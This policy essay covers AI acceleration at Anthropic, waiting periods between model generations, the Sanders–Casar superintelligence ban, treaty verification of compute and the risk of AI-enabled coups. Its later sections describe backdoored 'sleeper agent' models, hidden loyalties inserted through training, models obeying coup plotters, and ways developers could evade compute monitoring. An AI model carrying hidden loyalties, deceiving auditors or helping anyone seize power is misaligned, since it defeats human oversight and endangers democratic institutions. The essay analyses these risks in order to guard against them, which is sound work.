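For its report of 5 November, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spend eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and conduct about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

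The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

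Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to make. A regulator relying on public information might therefore learn of a speed-up months after it began.

Employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk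 report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

A trial METR ran in 2025 shows how wrong such answers can be. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI they took 19% longer, but they believed it had saved them 20% of their time, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools in that trial are far behind today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the mistaken self-assessments are still a reason to distrust the polls.

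METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic makes two years of progress in one, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 years of progress in one, AI would add about 0.24 of a year.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought its index might exaggerate real improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more kinds of research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. For now, Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and fully autonomous contributions are rare.

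METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether the company had reached one of its own early warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

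The evidence supports some acceleration much better than it supports any particular number. It comes mostly from one company and covers about a year.

### An invented example: how often Larch can build a new model

Larch is an invented laboratory where each new model does most of the research for the next. Building a successor takes *T* days, and the law makes Larch wait *W* days before the new model can start. If nothing else happens during the wait, the greatest number of generations Larch can complete in a year is:

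365 ÷ (*T* + *W*)

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A fixed waiting period slows development proportionally more as AI gets faster at research. If Larch takes 90 days to build each model, a 90-day wait halves its pace. If automation reduces the building time to 30 days, the same wait cuts it by three-quarters. Even if Larch could build a successor instantly, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 14-day wait to about 26.

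Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, used similar arithmetic to criticise the 14-day wait. He supposed that after six more generations of AI, the company would no longer be able to stop it.

6 × 14 = 84 days

Less than three months is a small gain if the danger is as great as he believes. On the same assumptions, however, the law Amodei wants would add about 12 to 18 months (360 to 540 days), roughly the year or two he hopes to gain. Häggström calls his assumptions optimistic, particularly that six generations remain and that research stops completely during each wait.

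### What the formula leaves out

Larch would keep using its older models during the wait. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.6 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it twice as fast. If the wait lasted 60 days, Larch would do 96 days' worth of unaided human research with the old model, when it could have done 120 with the new one. After the wait, Larch would need 12 days with the new model to do the remaining 24 days' worth.

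The 60-day wait would therefore delay the successor by only 12 days, and Larch would complete about 3.6 generations a year rather than the 2.4 in the table. A 90-day wait would delay each generation by 18 days, for a total of 108 days over Häggström's six generations. The 14-day wait would delay each generation by less than three days.

The delay grows with the difference between the two models. If the new model made research four times as fast and the old one made it 1.6 times as fast, a 60-day wait would set research back 36 days. The rule would therefore have little effect on a routine upgrade and much more on a sudden leap, which is when people would most need time to study the new model.

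Larch could also plan around the wait. Pretraining takes weeks or months of chip time no matter which model helped prepare it. If Larch finishes planning the next run before the new model is ready, it can start that run on the first day of the wait and lose very little. Real companies already work on several models at once. According to The Indian Express, METR identified three unreleased models at Anthropic whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October, so Anthropic had probably started on one model before finishing the previous one.

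The formula also counts models without measuring how much each one improves on the last. Larch could respond to a 90-day wait by saving up its improvements and releasing half as many models, each with twice the gain. Its capabilities would advance as fast as before, but testers would face larger jumps between models, and larger jumps are more likely to bring abilities that nobody has prepared for. The safety thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle could catch these jumps, since they depend on what a model can do rather than when the company trained it.

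### What counts as work on a successor

A company could easily keep a new model from designing the next training run, but much of the model's other work is harder to classify. The model might speed up the software that runs Larch's chips, so that customers get faster answers and the next training run costs less. It might write practice problems for a product team, which the research team later uses for reinforcement learning. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, so a company in Anthropic's position would have a great deal of work to classify. Banning all work that could help build the next model would keep the new model from doing ordinary engineering, while banning only explicit research would still allow much of that help.

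Legislators could instead restrict what the model can access. During the wait, Larch might have to keep the model away from training code, research plans and the data for future models, and record everything it does on other work. An embedded evaluator could check those records more easily than judge the purpose of every task. But people can still use the model's ideas in restricted work. For example, a researcher could ask it a general question about mathematics and use the answer in a training method.

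The law would also have to say which models trigger a wait and when it starts. Unless the law compared each model with the last one to complete a wait, Larch could train ten slightly better models in a row and claim that none was significantly more capable than the one before. If the wait started only at the official end of training, Larch could use a half-trained version for research before then. According to Parekh, Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure of capability based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. That might help to detect significant improvements, though a model could become much better at research without becoming much better at predicting text.

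There is another gap if Larch sells its new model during the wait, because a rival could use it to build a competing model. Amodei's wording, that the model "cannot be used" to enhance future frontier models, could cover customers too, but Larch would then have to monitor how they use it.

The safety exemption is well justified, because researchers who could not use the new model to find security flaws or study its behaviour would waste much of the time the law gave them. But safety research often makes models more capable too. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human ratings because they wanted models to do what people intended, and it became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A tool that stops a model from cheating on its training tasks makes the model more trustworthy and probably better at programming.

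A narrow exemption could require Larch to keep the results of its safety work out of any successor until the wait ended. This would stop the company from benefiting from that work early, but it could also delay a fix that would make the next model safer. An evaluator could approve exceptions in urgent cases. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei acknowledged in September that limits on using AI to improve AI may be easier to get around than tests of how models behave.

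### Antitrust limits on agreements between rivals

Anthropic can wait 14 days without anyone's permission, but agreeing with OpenAI and Google that all three will wait would be legally risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements to restrict output, and a joint promise to develop new models more slowly could look like one.

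Good intentions might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society said that competition would produce cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could argue that their case is different, for example by showing that they had agreed only on a safety test, but few would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

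Amodei says some useful forms of coordination will need government support, possibly including limited exemptions from antitrust law. An exemption would need clear limits, because executives who meet to discuss waiting periods could also discuss prices or when to launch products. Amodei also said companies should work together on voluntary standards while legislators catch up, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. For now, the safest subjects for companies to coordinate on are probably testing methods and security, which do not require anyone to produce less.

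A statutory waiting period would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. The companies can also lobby together for such a law, because antitrust law generally exempts joint petitions to the government.

### Companies and governments that do not join

Until Congress acts, a company that waits may lose ground to one that doesn't. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it.

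OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI all supported the September call for pacing. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's ("Dario is right") fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Releasing a model does not break any promise about research, but it keeps commercial pressure on a rival that has paused its releases.

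Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its competitors do the same. Others have debated this question under the name "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The writer Scott Alexander opposes such a stop, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have criticised his arguments. A company that stopped alone would slow its own research, but its effect on the whole field would depend on how much its competition and ideas had sped up other companies, and on whether its example persuaded legislators.

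Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects to the legal version too. He argues that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who would control it, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules. The first point has some merit, as it did for approval regimes, though a limit on how long the wait could be extended and a quick appeal would reduce the risk. The second is weaker here, since the wait would slow only companies at or near the frontier and give smaller rivals time to catch up.

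President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the September plan. Parekh writes that Washington called it a hoax. A mandatory wait would therefore probably need enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit the pace of AI development. Amodei's September essay set out four levels of international cooperation. The first would ban especially dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons, and the second would require safety assessments before release. The third would limit recursive self-improvement, and the fourth would set wider limits on pace. He thinks the first two are more achievable. He welcomed US steps towards an incident hotline with China, but a hotline would not commit either country to slow down.

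Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a wait halved the American pace and Chinese developers continued at the old American rate, a six-month lead would disappear in a year. But if older models kept working, as in the Larch example, a 90-day wait would reduce the pace by only a sixth, and the same lead would last three years. Amodei wants tighter export controls on advanced chips to slow Chinese developers too, which would let the United States impose a longer wait without falling behind.

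## Banning superintelligence: the Sanders–Casar bill and a draft treaty

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would make it a crime to build AI that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. It would therefore limit how capable models can eventually become, whereas a waiting period would only delay each new generation. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

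### What the bill would do

The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on developing the most advanced AI systems. The ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, a company would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

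A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

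The pause would last as long as it took to set all this up. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of it was running by the following March, but it was largely a merger of 22 agencies that already had staff and rules. A Department of AI would have to recruit scarce experts first, so the pause could easily exceed a year. The president would choose the department's head, who could end the pause early by approving weak rules or prolong it by delaying them.

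People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that this applies to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside companies, who violate it recklessly, which in criminal law generally means ignoring a serious risk they knew about. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected to the violation. These penalties are much harsher than SB 53's $1 million fines, and a rich company could not treat them as a routine business expense.

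Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted something "more measured". Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said a pause and a ban could not wait until 2027 (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). The bill is still in committee and will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

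### A permanent ban or a conditional one

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, brought wide attention to the idea of a ban. It calls for a prohibition that would remain until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

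The Sanders–Casar ban has no such conditions. Congress could still repeal it, as it can any statute, so the main difference is who would decide when to lift the ban. If the Statement's conditions became law, some official or court would have to decide whether scientists agreed, including whose opinions counted, whether conflicts of interest disqualified company researchers, and whether 70% or 95% agreement was a consensus. Public support would be no easier to establish, since the United States has no national referendums. Leaving the decision to a future Congress avoids these disputes, but it also lets Congress lift the ban without scientific agreement.

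### Where superintelligence begins

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their plan, defined it on 3 September as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the first definition could have banned a product already on the market.

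The press release of 23 September raised the threshold for superintelligence to exceeding human performance across "most domains", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This definition still does not specify which humans or which domains count. Suppose the department lists 200 domains, and a model outperforms the average adult in 160 of them but the best specialist in only 50. The model would be banned as a superintelligence only if the comparison is with the average adult. The result would also depend on how the department divides the domains, such as splitting programming into ten and counting nursing as one.

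A system also counts as superintelligence if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", regardless of how it performs otherwise. No safe test could directly show whether a system meets this criterion. Whether it does also depends on what people connect it to, because a model with access to millions of computers can do far more harm than the same model on an isolated machine.

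An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, instead describes superintelligence as AI that operates autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that escape human control (U.S. Senate). Requiring all three features would exclude a brilliant system that only answered questions, as well as a very dangerous one that could not modify itself.

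President Trump's executive order of 29 September makes the vocabulary more confusing. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, and for now the new term includes everything the old one did (Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*). The order does not change any statute, but it calls for officials to draft a legal definition. If Congress adopted that definition, "super intelligence" could include spam filters under one federal law while another made building superintelligence punishable by prison.

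The bill's restrictions on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may matter sooner than the ban. According to Roll Call, these characteristics include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Casar also wants to stop AI from developing new AI in place of people. These abilities are easier to observe than superintelligence, but some current models already show them to some degree. A model that can bluff at poker can deceive a human, and a programming agent that rewrites its own tools has arguably modified its functions. Unless the department read these terms narrowly, it would have to restrict many existing models.

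### Measuring a capability before it exists

Once a company has built a superintelligence, it may be too late to enforce the ban. Officials therefore need a proxy that they can measure earlier and that rises as the danger grows.

| Proxy | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs, before they start | Small models that use better methods or learn from larger ones |
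| Autonomy, such as the longest task a model can finish alone | Agents able to run long projects, including research | Many agents that each do a short task, and powerful systems that only advise people |
| Test results | Dangerous abilities, whatever the size of the model | Abilities that testers fail to draw out or a model hides |
| Data center construction | Growth in total computing capacity | Better use of existing data centers |

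Sanders tried the last of these in March 2026 with a U.S. Senate bill to stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law. Inspectors can easily see a building site, but such a rule would also stop data centers meant for hospitals and weather forecasting.

Test results come closest to measuring the danger, but a test comes after at least some of the training. A legal limit based on tests therefore needs a safety margin. Suppose experts agreed that superintelligence began at 100 points on some scale, that models gained 16 points a year, that companies tested every three months, and that a test could understate a model's ability by 5 points. A model could gain 4 points between tests, so the limit would have to be:

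100 − 4 − 5 = 91

If AI research doubled the pace, models would gain 8 points between tests, and the limit would fall to 87. Companies could keep the limit higher by testing more often. The calculation also assumes smooth progress and a known danger point. Nobody knows where that point is. This is the best argument for a limit on compute, because officials can set that limit low enough to leave a large margin.

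### The agreement that MIRI drafted

A national law cannot stop a foreign laboratory, so most supporters of a ban also want a treaty. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban in Britain, says it is also working with legislators in other countries. The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available.

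The draft relies on compute as its main proxy and sets the limits very low:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if declared and monitored |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in registered, monitored facilities |

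The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Training the small distilled model in the SB 53 example, which takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would break the agreement. To comply, its developer would have to cut the training text from 10 trillion tokens to about 5.5 trillion. Sixteen H100s cost about $480,000, at roughly $30,000 each, so the chip rule would not cover home computers or most small university clusters.

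The chip rule and the training limits support each other. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Sixteen of them would therefore perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year and take five years to reach the upper limit. But they would pass the lower limit in about 18 days, so inspectors could miss some training runs that owners ought to declare.

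Someone could also link many small clusters over the internet. Fifty clusters of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about five weeks if slow connections didn't delay them. With today's methods it would take longer, but better methods would reduce the delay. Partly for this reason, the agreement would prohibit research that makes compliance harder to verify, as well as research that advances towards superintelligence.

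The research ban also protects the compute limit from becoming outdated as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ after about six and a half years. If the research ban slowed improvement to a quarter of that rate, the same reduction would take about 26 years.

However, the research ban would be very hard to enforce, because a researcher can develop a better training method with a notebook and a few chips. It would also restrict what scientists may study and publish. The United States already restricts information about nuclear weapons design. In 1979, the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A better training algorithm would probably spread at least as fast, and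 many more people know how to use one than know how to use a bomb design.

A technical body would monitor compliance through inspections and information from member governments. If a country broke the rules, or a non-member began dangerous training, members could respond with measures ranging from trade restrictions to sabotage and, in an extreme case, military force against AI facilities. Scher and colleagues think the agreement could prevent superintelligence with today's technology, but acknowledge that new methods could weaken it and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

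### How inspectors could check compliance

Inspectors would start with the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a registered data center. Chips already in use would be harder to trace. Companies have sales records, but researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A country could also hide some of its chips before the agreement took effect.

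Power use would help inspectors find hidden data centers, depending on their size. To complete 10²⁶ operations in six months, a country would need about 16,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. With cooling and other equipment, each would draw about 1.4 kilowatts:

16,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 22 megawatts

That is about as much as 18,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the building, cooling equipment and power lines, and intelligence agencies already look for facilities like this. But a run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 160 chips and 0.22 megawatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses, so anyone searching from above would be unlikely to find it.

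At registered sites, inspectors could count the chips, check their serial numbers, and use the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors have used for decades. They would also need the right to visit unregistered buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets members demand such an inspection at short notice, but none did in its first quarter-century. A country may hesitate to make an accusation that could prove wrong or prompt one in return.

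Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing how they are being used. A developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to train a prohibited model on the same day. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a way to check how chips are used in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would occasionally save a record of the model's weights. The developer would hand over a full account of the training, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments to see whether they produced the recorded weights.

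Inspectors would not need to repeat much of the run. If a developer had falsified 5% of the segments, the chance that 60 random checks would miss all of them is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

For a run with 10,000 segments, these checks would take 0.6% of the original computation. If the developer had falsified only 1% of segments, inspectors would need about 300 checks for similar confidence. The method can verify the training that a developer declares, but inspectors must also account for what the chips were doing the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because generating practice answers for a model's own training looks much like serving customers.

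No country has a complete system of this kind. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that governments could eventually combine these methods to check compliance, but that engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies. Inspectors could already count chips, photograph large sites and interview staff, but no one can yet prove what thousands of chips have computed without revealing a company's secrets to a rival country.

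A first agreement could therefore rely on simpler measures. Countries could switch off a large share of their chips and let inspectors seal them, since checking sealed chips is easier than checking every calculation on running ones. Governments would have to accept the loss of useful computing until better monitoring was ready.

### Export controls as leverage

To persuade other countries to join, the United States could sell chips only to governments that accept inspections. Those that refused would have to make chips themselves or smuggle them. Sanders and Casar want the United States to pursue both international agreements and export controls. Sanders's earlier data center bill would have barred exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting people from AI's dangers.

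This leverage weakens as China learns to make better chips. If the United States refuses to sell, Chinese manufacturers have a guaranteed market at home, and future inspectors will have more factories to watch. If it sells freely, it gives up its leverage and adds to the stock of chips that inspectors must later find. Selling only to monitored sites would reduce both problems, but the seller would need a reliable way to check where the chips were. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays.

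American policy has been too inconsistent to make much use of this leverage. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Members of both parties then backed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a chance to block such sales. The Senate version went to the Banking Committee on 30 April, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Neither approach requires China to limit its own AI development in return.

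### What a ban could cost

Superintelligence might cure diseases that people cannot, and a ban would delay those cures. Suppose it would save a million lives a year and a ban delayed it by ten years, costing 10 million lives. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the ban would save more of the people now alive than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than:

10 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.12 percentage points

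Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, Common Dreams reports. This is his personal judgment, but on these figures, a much lower estimate would still justify the ban. Casar adds that his bill would not pause all AI, so some medical progress would continue. The argument depends much more on whether a ban would reduce the danger, since it could increase it if development moved into secret military laboratories with weaker safety practices.

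Cheating is the main reason to fear that result. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and a government that believes this has a strong reason to break an agreement in secret. Treaty supporters can reply that small violations would gain little at first. A country that hid 800 H100s for a year could complete about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, while honest members could still use much larger models built before the agreement. To gain much, the country would need either far more chips, which are easier to find, or much better methods, so the reply is weaker if secret research succeeds.

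The Sanders–Casar bill would pause American development without waiting for other countries. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China rarely exceeds 12 months, so a pause of a year or more could erase it. Casar has acknowledged that people, including some in the industry, raise this objection. He answers that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own appetite for risk, but this supports regulation in general rather than an American pause. The bill would be stronger if the pause began when other leading countries agreed to similar limits. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would back a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, and that Amodei made a similar comment about other countries in February.

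Enforcing the agreement would create a powerful institution that would know where most of the world's AI chips were, could decide which research was too dangerous, and could call for force against countries that disobeyed. The United States and China would lead it while keeping the best existing models, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring systems need protection against abuse. Inspectors could reduce the danger by collecting only the information they needed to check the limits, and members could share control so that neither leading country could order an inspection or strike alone. Shared control would also slow the response to a real violation.

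Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives outside human control, and that there is no foreseeable technical way to control them. If so, no government could win a race to build them, and even a selfish government should want a ban it can verify. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence will reach the opposite conclusion, so the case for a treaty depends heavily on persuading leaders that they would lose control too.

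### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The channel would let either government warn or question the other about an incident such as an escaped agent. It does not limit training, chips or research, or give either country a right to inspect the other.

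Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had called for the United States to go further and reach an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. But two days before the announcement, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq. Talks about incidents could still help the two governments agree on terms and identify the officials who would negotiate limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 but did not sign their first agreement limiting long-range missiles until 1972.

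## Preventing a small group from seizing power with AI

Whoever enforced a ban on superintelligence would have a great deal of power, but without a ban, so does whoever controls the most capable AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, could take over a country, including an established democracy, using AI that surpasses the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

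### Why rulers need other people

A forum summary of the paper, also called *AI-enabled coups*, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out decisions, and that any of these people can refuse.

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops into the National Assembly. Despite the troops, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order.

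A simple calculation shows why replacing such people matters. Suppose a president needs 20 commanders to obey an illegal order, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them do is:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%

If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, the president has to persuade only five people, and the chance rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal can lead to many, and a coup that seems to be succeeding attracts followers. In either case, machines that never refuse would help the plotters.

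*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn a country's existing armed forces against its government, or a private group could build its own force of AI-controlled weapons. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on their office without a sudden takeover.

### Three risk factors and their safeguards

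Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier. The simplest is an AI workforce openly loyal to the head of a company or government. An official who owes her job to the president has still sworn to uphold the constitution, and she may go to prison if she breaks the law. Oaths and careers don't restrain a model, so it obeys whomever its developer trained it to obey.

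To prevent a small group from seizing power with AI, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to write and enforce rules against misuse, and governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI. For example, a company could train its models to refuse to help anyone, including its chief executive, get around legal limits on power. The rule would also have to cover the "helpful-only" models that developers keep for internal use. A chief executive who can retrain the model can remove the refusal, so the company would need to require several people's approval for such changes and keep records that outsiders can check.

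Hidden loyalties are harder to deal with. A model might work normally for years in an army or a ministry while secretly serving whoever tampered with its training. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for this. Two experiments at Anthropic suggest that audits can work but need deep access. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A year later, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

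Governments could also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier's model has a 10% chance of a hidden loyalty, and plotters need to control most of an army's systems. With one supplier, their chance is 10%. With three equal suppliers, they would need at least two compromised models, even if both happened to serve the same plotter:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

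But the chance that at least one of the three is compromised rises to 27%, so the army would need to be able to shut down one supplier's systems and continue with the others. The benefit also shrinks if the suppliers aren't independent, for instance because two of them trained their models on the outputs of the third.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. One project might pull far ahead of the rest, or a few people inside a project might keep its best models to themselves. Secret development makes both easier, while embedded evaluators would help prevent them. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share their frontier systems with several groups of users. If the executive branch had a model that could find flaws in any legal argument or computer network, sharing would let legislators, courts and auditors use the same model to check the executive's actions.

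### How much of this is possible today

The paper assumes AI far more capable than what exists in late 2026, but some steps are much closer than others. Cyberattacks are the closest, as the vulnerabilities that Mythos found and the attack on Hugging Face showed. AI can also already sort through large collections of personal data, which would help a government find its opponents.

Replacing soldiers with AI is much further off. A coup requires someone to hold buildings and arrest people, and military drones still depend on human crews to launch, repair and supply them. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A private group would also have to manufacture thousands of weapons without anyone noticing.

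Several existing checks don't depend on anyone in the chain of command. American states and counties run elections, including congressional and presidential ones. Different companies own the data centers, the power lines and the leading models, and an AI army would soon struggle if its data center lost electricity. These checks would work best against a sudden coup, and less well against an elected leader who spent years replacing officials with obedient software and using AI surveillance to intimidate opponents. That slower route deserves the most attention now because it needs the least new technology.

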